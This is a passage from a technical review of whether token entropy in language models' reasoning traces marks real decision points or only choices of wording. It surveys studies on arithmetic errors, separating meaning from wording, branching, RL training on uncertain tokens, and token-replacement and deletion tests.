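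More recent models still have trouble with carries. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studies addition errors at "close carries", which are near the boundary between carrying and not carrying. For some models, especially Gemma 3 27B, the errors fit a rule in which each close carry has the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others.

Small chances of error add up under this rule. If the chance of error at each close carry is 5%, the model will get a sum with 15 close carries right only 46% of the time. If the model's probabilities matched that chance, with 0.95 on the right digit and 0.05 on one wrong digit, the entropy at each close carry would be only 0.20 nats. The model would then get most of these sums wrong without producing any high-entropy digits. Its probabilities may not match its error rate, and entropy could then be even less informative.

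In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small base models on 16,991 multiplication problems. Errors in the higher digits were more often off by one because of a carry. In small Qwen models, wrong digits toward the right-hand end usually had the right parity, such as one even digit in place of another. The researchers infer that these models track parity more reliably than the exact digit. A model that gave the five even digits equal probability would have an entropy of 1.61 nats. But it could also choose the wrong even digit confidently, with low entropy, and counting errors can't distinguish the two cases.

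### Entropy at computed numbers

Calculation slips are still a common cause of wrong answers. For *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models. Calculation errors were the most common type for every model and made up most of the errors by GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5. The experts assigned each answer to the first category that applied, with calculation last among the error types, so an answer with both a slip and a wrong formula did not count as a slip.

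To test whether entropy reveals such errors, researchers have to separate calculated numbers from copied ones. In *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, Wang and Zhang (2026) treated a number as calculated if it did not appear in the question. In the theater problem, 408 and 402 would count as calculated, but 17, 24 and 6 would not. For each solution, they took the highest entropy at any calculated number and called the solution confident if that entropy was below 0.69 nats, the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

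The table shows the share of confident solutions after standard training and after training that also rewarded well-placed confidence.

| Model | Training | Confident, wrong answer | Confident, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Standard | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | With confidence reward | 15.3% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With confidence reward | 10.4% | 16.7% |

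After standard training, this measure was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. Llama's wrong solutions had high confidence slightly more often than its right ones. The models always output their most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the wrong numbers.

About 80% of Llama's correct solutions contained at least one computed number with an entropy of 0.69 nats or more. This is compatible with the low average for digits, because a few high-entropy numbers can have little effect on an average over many low-entropy ones. But high entropy doesn't necessarily reflect uncertainty about the arithmetic. After "She has", a model may split its probability between "9" and "a total of 9" even if no other number is likely.

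The definition of a computed number is also crude. It would include the "2" that labels a second step if the question contained no 2, and exclude a calculated result that matches a number in the question. Qwen2.5 writes each digit as a separate token, so unless the researchers joined the digits back into whole numbers, the "2" in a copied "24" could count as computed.

The confidence reward gave the model a bonus for low entropy at computed numbers when its answer was right and a larger penalty when it was wrong. After training with this reward, confident solutions were about twice as common among Llama's right answers as among its wrong ones. Entropy at computed numbers can therefore become more informative with training. The reward may not explain the whole change, because these models had also learned from solutions that used variable names in place of numbers.

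The reward worked best when it used the entropy of the least certain number. Llama's average accuracy over six problem sets was then 77.3%, compared with 76.0% without a confidence reward and 75.4% when the reward used the average entropy of all computed numbers. Using the average also lowered accuracy slightly in two of the other three models, but raised it slightly in Qwen3-8B. If one number in a solution is uncertain and the rest are nearly certain, the average mostly reflects the certain ones.

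A number can also be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. In one of the paper's examples, an employee would receive a pension of $50,000 a year after 40 years of work. After the first 20 years, she earns 5% of that pension for each further year, and she leaves after 30, so the right answer is $25,000 a year. Llama, before this training, treated the question as one about compound interest. It correctly multiplied $2,000,000 by 2.6533 to get $5,306,600. Low entropy would be reasonable for that number, even though the calculation was irrelevant to the question. Wang and Zhang describe the failure as a misreading, but Llama also made an arithmetic error when it gave 5% of $5,306,600 as $265,830 instead of $265,330.

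Individual traces show both confident and uncertain mistakes. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) compares one right response with one wrong one to examine whether low-entropy tokens in wrong responses are overconfident mistakes or sound steps. In both responses, the low-entropy tokens often carried out steps on a path the model had already chosen. In a trace from *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, by contrast, the model wrote "x-2=e", and the mistaken "e" had high entropy.

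## How much of the uncertainty is only a choice of wording

High entropy at a wrong symbol may reflect uncertainty about the reasoning, but at "Thus" it may only mean that "So" or "Therefore" would have served equally well. Entropy can't distinguish these cases because it counts each token as a separate option, even when several mean the same thing.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes a related problem with multiple-choice questions. If the right option is "computer", a model may give much of the probability to "PC", which means the same but isn't on the list. A wrong option can then score higher than "computer". In a reasoning trace, competition between wordings raises the entropy at a position without adding an alternative that differs in meaning.

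### Splitting entropy into meaning and wording

Suppose we sort the possible next tokens into groups, so that all the tokens in a group mean the same thing. The entropy then splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = entropy over meanings + average entropy over wordings given the meaning

The average weights each meaning by its probability.

In the theater example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.3 each to "So", "Thus" and "Therefore" after "408 seats." and 0.1 to "But", the first three words all continue the argument. The probability of continuing is therefore 0.9, and the probability of changing direction is 0.1. The entropy of that choice is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33 nats. The choice among the three equally likely words for continuing has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Weighted by the 0.9 probability of continuing, it contributes about 0.99 nats. "But"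 has no synonym among the candidates, so it adds no uncertainty about wording.

The table compares this position with one where the model splits its probability evenly between "So" and "But". The parts in the first column don't quite add up because of rounding.

| Entropy (nats) | "So", "Thus", "Therefore" at 0.3 each, "But" at 0.1 | "So" at 0.5, "But" at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.31 | 0.69 |
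| Meaning: go on or turn | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Wording | 0.99 | 0 |

Token entropy is much higher at the position with four candidates than at the one with two, but three quarters of the 1.31 nats at the four-candidate position comes from the choice of wording. Whether the reasoning will change direction is much less certain at the position where the only candidates are "So" and "But".

The result depends on how we group the tokens. "So" can also introduce a new idea, as in "So let me look at the front row". If we put "So" in its own group, the meaning part rises from 0.33 to 0.90 nats and the wording part falls to 0.42.

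Single tokens often can't be grouped by meaning. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty measures, calls a single token "too fine to carry a meaning". For example, "Let" may begin "Let me check" or "Let x be the number of rows", and the model has not yet written the words that distinguish the two.

Researchers therefore usually group longer pieces of text. To compute semantic entropy, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) samples several traces for the same question, groups the final answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. If eight of ten traces end in some version of "402 seats" and two in "408", the entropy is 0.50 nats however the answers are worded. Because this measure compares only final answers, it can't show which step was uncertain.

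Differences in meaning don't always affect the answer either. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about which claim to make next, about how to word it, and about the information it gives. Only uncertainty about the information matters for checking facts. In a reasoning trace, the choice of the next claim can matter too, because it may decide the method, but often the answer is the same either way. For example, a model could reach 402 by multiplying 17 by 24 and subtracting 6, or by multiplying 16 by 24 and adding 18. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty about meaning would therefore include some choices that don't affect the answer.

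### Few uncertain tokens belong to planning phrases

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, compared high-entropy tokens with planning tokens, which they define by function. Planning tokens belong to phrases that set the direction of the work, such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases without labeling them by hand, the researchers took three steps:

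1. They extracted every sequence of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions, and used a language model that represents meaning as numbers to group sequences that mean the same.
2. For each group, they counted how many solutions contained at least one of its phrases.
3. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

Every token inside one of these phrases counts as a planning token, and everything else counts as execution, including calculations and formatting.

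The researchers then marked the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. Most planning tokens were in this group, but they made up less than 10% of it. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that high entropy is a poor stand-in for strategic function, and that many high-entropy tokens may only vary the phrasing or the calculation. This conflicts with the proposal by Wang and colleagues, in their study of Qwen3, that high-entropy tokens are generally forks.

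The 10% figure is low partly because planning tokens are rare. A trace of 10,000 tokens has 3,000 in the top 30% by entropy. If 270 of those are planning tokens, and they make up 60% of all planning tokens, the trace contains 450 planning tokens. Even if all 450 had high entropy, they would make up only 15% of the high-entropy group.

The definition of planning could also make the count too low or too high. Single words such as "Wait" and "Suppose" count only when they are part of a listed phrase, and the researchers say that their list is not exhaustive, so some of the other 90% may well be planning. They also expected planning phrases to be common across solutions but sparse within each one, yet the three steps test only how common a phrase is across solutions, so a stock phrase such as "is equal to" could pass. A token outside a planning phrase could also be an uncertain result rather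 than a choice of wording. The comparison therefore doesn't measure what share of entropy comes from wording.

A training experiment in the same paper adds some evidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with group relative policy optimization, then repeated the training with an extra reward for high entropy at every token. Entropy rose and the answers became longer, but accuracy was lower on five of six mathematics sets. Most of the loss was on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 77.6% to 57.4%, close to the 55.6% the model scored before either run. The other four losses were between 0.3 and 3.7 points.

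When they instead gave planning tokens 20% more credit in successful attempts and 20% less blame in failed ones, accuracy was 1.8 to 8.4 points higher than with the standard method on all six sets. With a Llama model, the same change raised accuracy on four sets and lowered it on two. These results fit the view that much token-level variety is useless to the model, although giving the same bonus to an equal number of other tokens would be a stricter test.

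### Some of the choices are about layout

Some of the entropy comes from spaces, brackets and typesetting commands rather than words. *TreeAdv* (2026) trains a model by having it branch into several continuations at uncertain positions, but it never branches at these tokens, however high their entropy, because different choices there rarely lead to different reasoning. Typesetting commands were also prominent in the more uncertain half of the tokens in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*.

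Uncertainty is also common near paragraph breaks. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measured entropy in wrong answers to AIME problems. Breaks made up only 2–3% of positions, but 18–35% of the most uncertain positions (the top 5%) were within two tokens of one. The paper concludes that every paragraph boundary is a forking point.

The concentration is less striking than it looks. There can be five times as many positions within two tokens of a break as there are breaks. Those positions can make up 10–15% of the trace, so they would contain 10–15% of the uncertain positions by chance. A new paragraph can also open in many ways even when its content is already settled. After "408 seats.", a model that is certain to check the front row next could begin with "Now", "Next", "However", "But" or "The".

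### Testing a fork by writing onward

The surest way to tell whether the choice between two candidate words is only one of wording is to have the model continue from each. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) built a test on this principle in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*. They object that using entropy to find forks in the reasoning also picks out positions where the candidates are near-synonyms, such as one where the model is uncertain between "company" and "company's".

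Their task was to decide whether two numbers in a financial document refer to the same fact, such as a company's treasury shares at the end of a given year. They used versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained in different ways. For each response, the test works as follows:

1. Find the five positions with the highest entropy.
2. At each position, replace the token with each of the three most likely alternatives.
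3. Have the model write ten continuations from each replacement.
4. Call the position a fork if, for at least one replacement, more than half of the continuations end in a different final answer from the original response.

This takes 150 continuations per response. In one example, the choices at the positions that passed were between "2024" and "2023", "transferred" and "financial", and "different" and "consistent".

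The test compares only the final yes-or-no answer, so it does not distinguish a synonym from a replacement that leads the model to the same answer by different reasoning. It can therefore miss changes in the reasoning.

The test can also be too lenient. Ten continuations are few, and the test doesn't compare them with new continuations from the original token. Suppose half of all continuations end in yes and half in no, whichever word comes next. Each replacement then has a 38% chance that six or more of its ten answers differ from the original answer. With three replacements, the position has a 76% chance of passing as a fork, although the word has no effect. Running ten new continuations from the original token as well would reveal such cases.

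Pang and colleagues list the tokens that passed most often, but not the share of candidates that passed, so we can't tell from their results how many uncertain positions were only choices of wording. For a model trained first on human-written explanations and then with rewards, the list included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating income". The lists for models trained in two other ways had more general words, such as "but", "if", "because" and "possible". By this test, some uncertain connectives do more than vary the style. Words such as "different" and "not" are weaker evidence, because they often state the verdict itself, so replacing them changes the answer almost by definition.

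### Branching where the candidates differ in meaning

Estimating from the candidate tokens whether they mean different things takes less computation. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where the model was uncertain between "can" and "need" but wrote identical text after either word.

Their method takes the 20 most likely tokens and compares their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. The score is one minus the average similarity of two tokens drawn at random according to their probabilities. With two equally likely tokens, the score is 0.05 if their similarity is 0.9, and 0.45 if it is 0.1. The entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases. The researchers multiply this score by the entropy to choose where to branch. Their published formula leaves out the "one minus", which would make the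 product highest where the model is certain, so the omission is probably a mistake in the write-up.

They trained three models with each way of choosing branch points, then gave each model eight attempts per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly at least once, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Where training branched | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
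|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 29.9 | 48.1 | 49.0 |
| Highest entropy | 30.3 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| Most different candidates | 30.9 | 50.6 | 53.7 |
| Entropy and difference combined | 31.7 | 51.2 | 55.8 |

Branching where entropy was highest worked barely better than branching at random, while taking the meaning of the candidates into account helped more. These differences are uncertain because the researchers report each model's best score during training, and two of the sets have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem in either set raises the average by 0.8 points. The models also wrote fairly short solutions, without the long working of a reasoning model.

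Embeddings only roughly reflect meaning in context. Digits tend to have similar embeddings, so the method may treat 7 and 8 as near-synonyms, even though choosing the wrong one would make the calculation wrong.

Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, compared continuations from the same branch point, measuring their difference as one minus the similarity of their embeddings. The average difference was 0.1065 when they branched at the most uncertain tokens and 0.0796 when they branched at random. If uncertain tokens were mostly choices between synonyms, continuations from them should not have differed more than continuations from random branch points.

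Yet branching at the most uncertain tokens solved only 12.0% of problems, compared with 13.3% for evenly spaced branches and 17.3% for branches at the start of the most uncertain sentences. Yu and colleagues attribute this to clustering, which led the model to keep rewriting the same short passage. The chosen tokens lay within 5% of the trace's length of each other in 23.6% of pairs, compared with 12.9% for the sentence method. Raw token entropy can therefore be a poor guide to where to branch, even when the alternatives differ in meaning.

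### Averaging over a short window

Averaging entropy over several tokens is another way to reduce the influence of isolated word choices. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assigns each token the average entropy of a short window that begins with it. The paper uses models of 3 and 7 billion parameters that handle both images and text.

The invented figures below show how a window of four tokens can reverse a ranking.

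| Token | Its own entropy (nats) | Entropy of the next three tokens | Window average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thus" | 1.10 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "but" | 0.05 | 1.20, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.71 |

"Thus" is one of several words that could introduce a predictable clause. "But" is nearly certain, perhaps because the sentence began "It looks as if the answer is 408", although the objection that follows is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues note that words such as "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even when they mark an important turn, but don't report how often this happens.

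The paper reports that window entropy detected "reasoning-critical" tokens better than single-token entropy. Windows of four to eight tokens worked best, and those of 16 to 32 did worse because they took in too many predictable tokens. The paper measured detection by F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the critical tokens and raises few false alarms. It plots these scores as curves and gives no values in the text, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

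It is also unclear how tokens were labeled critical. The only labeling the paper describes is a word list, for which GPT judged whether each candidate token was relevant to reasoning. GPT kept words such as "but", "however", "therefore" and "thus" and excluded digits and letters such as "A". If this list supplied the labels, the experiment shows that window entropy is better at finding connectives and similar words, but not that the reasoning depended on them. Every "thus" would also count as critical, even one the model could have replaced with "so".

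Averaging uncertainty over a window also can't remove the effect of wording entirely. A passage such as "we can also see from this that" may offer several harmless choices of wording in a row, so its average uncertainty would be high. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, which looks for runs of uncertain tokens, has the same weakness.

"But" can have low entropy in some uses and still appear on lists of uncertain words, because those lists combine many uses. *ETR* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a response to a MATH-500 problem in which steps containing "but" and "wait" have high entropy. A step can be uncertain as a whole even if its connective is easy to predict.

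### A noisy signal can still narrow the search

The finding that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens is a serious objection to treating each high-entropy token as a decision. It is a weaker objection to using entropy as a filter, because most planning tokens are in the high-entropy group. In the invented trace of 10,000 tokens, searching only the 3,000 most uncertain ones would find 270 of the 450 planning tokens. Planning tokens make up 9% of those 3,000 tokens but only 2.6% of the other 7,000.

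Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If a program stops the model at every uncertain token, more than nine in ten interruptions will fall outside planning phrases. If entropy only selects candidates for a closer test, the false alarms waste some computing time. Pang and colleagues use entropy this way, starting their test with the five most uncertain positions. As a result, they can't find a fork where the model was nearly certain, such as at a predictable "but".

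## Whether uncertain tokens steer the answer

Searching among uncertain tokens makes sense only if some of them change the answer. Researchers have tested this by changing how a model picks its uncertain tokens, by training it on those tokens alone, and by replacing or deleting parts of finished traces. The evidence for entropy is strongest in the training experiments and weakest in the deletion experiments.

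### Changing the temperature at uncertain positions

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems using two temperatures, one for tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats, the cut-off for the top fifth of tokens, and one for the rest. They held one temperature at 1 and varied the other.

Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the uncertain positions improved accuracy, while raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense. The researchers take this to confirm that high-entropy tokens act as forks.

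Part of the result would appear even if no uncertain token affected the answer. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.999 and a thousand unsuitable tokens share the rest equally. The chance of sampling an unsuitable token rises from 0.1% at temperature 1 to 9% at temperature 1.5 and 50% at temperature 2. With four plausible tokens at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, temperature 2 only makes their probabilities more equal. Extra randomness therefore ruins the text at positions where one token is nearly certain, regardless of which steps are important.

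The harm from lowering the temperature at uncertain positions is more informative, because it means the model does worse when it chooses the most probable token more often there. But a trace of 10,000 tokens has about 2,000 such positions, and the experiment changed the temperature at all of them at once. A model that nearly always chooses the most probable token may also get stuck repeating a passage, which would lower accuracy even if the reasoning contained no mistake.

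### Training on the uncertain fifth

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with a variant of group relative policy optimization. They compared ordinary training with runs in which only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch contributed to the update. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

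| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top fifth | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

On AIME 2025, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 11.04 points higher than it did with full training. Each score comes from 480 attempts, so the differences have a standard error of up to about 3 points from sampling alone. Sampling luck is unlikely to explain the 11-point gain, but it could easily explain the smallest model's 0.83-point gain. Variation between training runs would add to the error.

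Training on the other 80% of tokens made the 8-billion-parameter model much worse than full training did.

Wang and colleagues think the uncertain tokens help by encouraging exploration. Average entropy stayed higher when the model trained on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens than when it trained on the top 10%, the top 50% or all of them. The model therefore kept trying different routes, and training could reinforce the successful ones. Traces on AIME 2025 also grew longer, by 31% in the largest model and 71% in the middle-sized one. Longer traces may explain some of the gain, though the smallest model's traces grew by 37% with almost no benefit.

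Two later papers compared weighting tokens by entropy with weighting them at random. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave tokens a bonus in training that rose with their entropy. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 52.5 over five problem sets, compared with 51.3 for equal weights and 51.1 for random weights. *TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave full credit to the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy and less to the rest. Qwen2.5-7B-Math trained this way reached 41% on AIME 2024, compared with 36% for both equal and random weights. Entropy thus seems to pick out tokens that are useful for training, although the benefit varies a lot.

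Not every attempt to use token uncertainty has worked. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) separated uncertainty about connectives and formatting from uncertainty about content. They preregistered two training interventions, and neither had a detectable effect.

### Why a useful training token need not be a hard step

When a model draws a token with probability *p* in training, the update changes that token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.001 for a digit with a probability of 0.999 and 0.7 for a "Wait" with a probability of 0.3. Leaving out the near-certain tokens therefore removes little from the update, and training on them alone gives the model little to learn from. This could explain why training on the most uncertain fifth of tokens is enough and why training on the other 80% works badly, even if few of the uncertain tokens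 decide an answer. It doesn't explain why the larger models did better when the other 80% were left out.

A step can also be essential to the answer without being useful for training. If the model multiplies 17 by 24 correctly in every attempt, the answer depends on the product, but there are no wrong products for training to correct. Conversely, sampling other words in place of "Suppose" may lead to a better method on a few problems out of thousands. Training can benefit from those few, although in most traces "Assume" would have led to the same answer.

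### Replacing one token at a time

Uncertain connectives influence the words that follow them. Papamichalis and Ruane found that, in a distilled reasoning model, the choice of connective reveals 0.81 nats of information about the next content token. For comparison, a connective that fully determined a 50/50 choice between two words would reveal 0.69 nats. But some of this influence is grammatical, because "Since" and "Thus" introduce different kinds of clause. Researchers have to follow the trace to the final answer to find out whether a token steers it.

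Li and colleagues did this with a replacement test:

1. Take a trace that reached the right answer.
2. At one position, replace the token with the model's second most likely choice.
3. Let the model continue, always taking the most probable next token.
4. Call the original token causal if the new answer is wrong.

They ran the test on 500 traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which has no training in long reasoning. They ranked the tokens by entropy and by two scores of their own, and counted how many causal tokens appeared near the top of each ranking. Both their scores placed substantially more causal tokens near the top than entropy did at every cut-off.

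Their two scores have an advantage over entropy because they use the answer. One score blanks out a token, keeps the rest of the trace, and measures the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions of the final answer. The other approximates this by adding slight noise to the tokens' embeddings and calculating how sensitive the answer is to each token. Entropy depends only on the text before the token, so we would expect it to do worse.

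The test also counts tokens that merely restate the result, which few people would call a hard step. If a trace contains "so the answer is 402", replacing "402" can make the final answer wrong. Blanking it out can also shift the predicted answer, because the model would otherwise copy it.

More importantly, the test doesn't account for how likely the replacement was. Suppose the model gives "408" a probability of 0.999 and "418" most of the rest. The test inserts "418", the trace ends at 412, and "408" counts as causal. In ordinary use, the model would make this mistake about once in a thousand attempts. The test finds places where a mistake would change the answer, including many where a mistake is very unlikely. Entropy can't identify these unlikely cases, because it is low wherever the alternatives are improbable.

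The opposite problem can occur at an uncertain position, where the second choice may be a near-synonym of the first, one of the false forks Pang and colleagues describe, while the third would have changed the answer.

Always continuing with the most probable token also gives only one ending per replacement. If the original trace was randomly sampled, some answers might have changed even if the original token had been kept.

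### Disturbing many tokens together

Zhang, Min and colleagues disturbed 5% of the tokens in successful traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points when they chose the tokens that scored highest on their own measure, and by 3.2 points when they chose tokens at random.

Their score combines entropy with a second signal, the distance between the predictions of the model in training and a fixed reference model. If *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for the same token, the distance is

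d = 1 − Σ √(p q)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. Multiplying it by entropy gives a high score only where the model is uncertain and has also moved away from the reference.

The 17.6-point loss therefore doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, but some evidence suggests that entropy contributes. Zhang, Min and colleagues labeled important tokens with the help of a larger model and by masking or redrawing tokens to see whether the outcome changed. Distance alone identified these tokens with an AUROC of 0.68, and combining it with entropy raised the AUROC to 0.80. Training with weights based only on entropy gave 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 40% for distance alone and 43% for the two combined.

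The comparison with random tokens may also be uneven. The traces averaged about 820 tokens, so disturbing 5% of them meant disturbing about 41. A random 41 would include many that the model was almost certain of. If the researchers disturbed tokens by redrawing them from the model's predictions, most of those near-certain tokens would have stayed the same. Disturbing random tokens would then look harmless because it changed so little of the text.

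Some of the paper's entropy figures are also hard to believe. It divides entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size and reports averages of 0.41 to 0.47. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 0.41 corresponds to 4.7 nats, which is as uncertain as an even choice among about 110 tokens at a typical position. Text with that much uncertainty would be close to gibberish. In Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found no more than 0.672 nats at four fifths of the positions they measured. In one of the paper's examples, a token has a training weight of 6.4, although the published formula and settings allow at most 2.7 for its score. The 17.6-point figure comes from the same scoring method, so it needs confirmation.

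### Banning a word throughout the trace

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, tested whole words and symbols instead of single positions. They had trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate a 30-billion-parameter one, with the long-reasoning mode switched off in both. They call the tokens on which the two models persistently disagreed "Rock Tokens". These include "So", "Wait", line breaks and all ten digits.

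Each of 200 candidate tokens was banned in turn throughout every answer. On MATH-500, 193 bans made no clear difference to accuracy, seven lowered it and none raised it. The effect of a ban was almost unrelated to the token's average entropy, with correlations below 0.07 in absolute value. This held for either model's entropy, and also on a test of instruction following.

The near-zero correlations are weak evidence, because most of the measured effects may be noise. If no ban had any effect, 200 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about ten false positives. The researchers found seven significant effects on MATH-500 and three on the other benchmark, and none survived a correction for the number of tests. All ten lowered accuracy, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times if rises and falls were equally likely, so some of the effects are probably real. But the tokens flagged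 on MATH-500 include "arms" and "programs", which seem unlikely to matter in mathematics. Random errors in the measured effects would hide most of any true relationship with entropy.

Banning a word also shows only whether the model can do without it. A model that can't write "So" can write "Thus", and models in other experiments found substitutes for suppressed reflective words. An average over all uses of a word can't distinguish cases where the model was uncertain about writing "Wait" from cases where it wrote the word automatically.

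In the same study, the smaller model lost much less accuracy when it ignored the Rock Tokens and the text around them during training than when it ignored random stretches with similar word frequencies. A model may therefore learn relatively little from words such as "So" and "Wait" when it is imitating another model. This doesn't contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, who trained with rewards and chose tokens by entropy.

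### Deleting sentences from a finished trace

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* tested which parts of a trace a model needs to answer, using traces from six reasoning models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. It kept some sentences from each trace, deleted the rest, and added "Therefore, the answer is" so that the model had to answer at once. It chose which sentences to keep by lowest average entropy, by highest average entropy, or at random, with the same token limit for each method.

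The main score is accuracy relative to the full trace, averaged over different amounts of deletion, so a score of 1 means no loss. On AIME 2025, keeping random sentences scored between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the model. Keeping the high-entropy sentences scored 0.06 to 0.08 lower than that in every model. Keeping the low-entropy sentences scored between 0.13 lower and 0.01 higher than keeping random ones. On a set of logic puzzles, keeping the high-entropy sentences again did no better than keeping random ones in any of the six models.

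Random selection probably works well because traces repeat themselves. If five sentences state the answer and half of all sentences are kept at random, there is a 97% chance of keeping at least one of the five. If only a fifth are kept, the chance is 67%. Papamichalis and Ruane found that between a quarter and a half of the accuracy from shortened traces came from restated answers. Once they removed the restated answers, no method of scoring tokens did better than keeping a random unbroken block of text.

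A sentence can therefore determine the answer while the model is writing but no longer be needed once the trace is finished. For example, "Wait, the front row has 6 fewer" may be the reason the model gets 402, but after writing "402 seats", the model can copy the number without that sentence. Deletion tests show which sentences in a finished trace contain its results, and an uncertain sentence such as "Maybe there is another way" doesn't contain any.

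The study's experiment on keeping individual tokens supports this reading. The researchers restored the internal activity that the kept tokens had in the full trace. To retain 90% of their original accuracy on AIME 2025, the six models then needed on average 9% of the trace when the kept tokens were numbers, 22% when they were low-entropy, 32% when they were random and 78% when they were high-entropy. The restored activity can also carry information from earlier text, so the numbers themselves may not have contained everything the models used.

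The study also describes an earlier experiment with the opposite result. On 50 problems, removing up to 80% of low-entropy steps, which held 45% of the tokens, left accuracy unchanged, while removing high-entropy or random steps lowered it sharply. The two studies divided and selected text differently. If the earlier study removed the same number of steps each time, random deletion may have removed more text, which would put it at a disadvantage.

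### Resampling from points along the trace

Resampling can detect a decisive step even if later text makes it redundant. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at successive points and had the model finish them 128 times from each point. The share of right answers estimates the chance of success from that point.

If the chance rises sharply, the model has just completed a step it often fails. If the chance stays flat, the model can reproduce the step reliably, though it may still need that step. The researchers give long multiplication as an example. In the theater problem, "408" would leave the chance flat if the model always gets the product right.

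On AIME 2024, 36% of the correct traces analyzed from Qwen3-32B contained a sharp rise in the chance of success, and 18% contained a sharp drop. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 55% and 41%. In one trace from Qwen2.5-7B, the chance of success fell while the model used an unhelpful approach. It rose when the model inferred that two unknowns had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation.

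*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) estimated the chance of success at 128 line breaks in one AIME 2025 trace from OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. It then compared two methods for choosing ten of the breaks. The uncertainty-based method looked for text with high average surprise, meaning that the sampled tokens had low probabilities. The other method asked the model for its current answer at every break and looked for sudden changes in the answer. The changes in the chance of success at the chosen breaks totaled 0.44 for the surprise method and 1.56 for the answer method.

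These totals are less reliable than they look, because each estimate came from only 16 completions. If the true chance of success stayed at 0.5, neighboring estimates would still differ by about 0.14 on average, so the differences across ten breaks could add up to 1.4 without any real change. The placement of the breaks is more convincing. Six of the ten breaks chosen by surprise fell in a stretch where the model was already succeeding every time. A model that has settled on its answer can still be uncertain about how to check or present it.

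This was one trace, but a method based on changes in the model's answer also ranked first in all eight combinations of model and problem set that the paper tested. Uncertainty was still slightly better than chance. The paper cites an earlier comparison of sampling methods in which branching at surprising tokens gave a pass rate 2.1 points higher than branching at random.

Forks can be mathematical symbols as well as words. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used the model's confidence to choose where to branch, and on AIME problems, the most common tokens at those points were variables, operators and digits. On AIME 2024, 83% of the branches came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. The paper concludes that these points are important for getting the answer right. But if key steps take up most of a solution, most randomly chosen points would also fall in or right after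 one.

### Why the tests disagree

The table shows how the interventions differ. The training experiments are not in it, because they change the model instead of a trace.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Randomness at uncertain or other positions | Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | Accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | One token, to the second choice | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Whether a right answer becomes wrong |
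| Zhang, Min and colleagues | 5% of tokens together | Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | One word or symbol, banned everywhere | Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode off | Accuracy |
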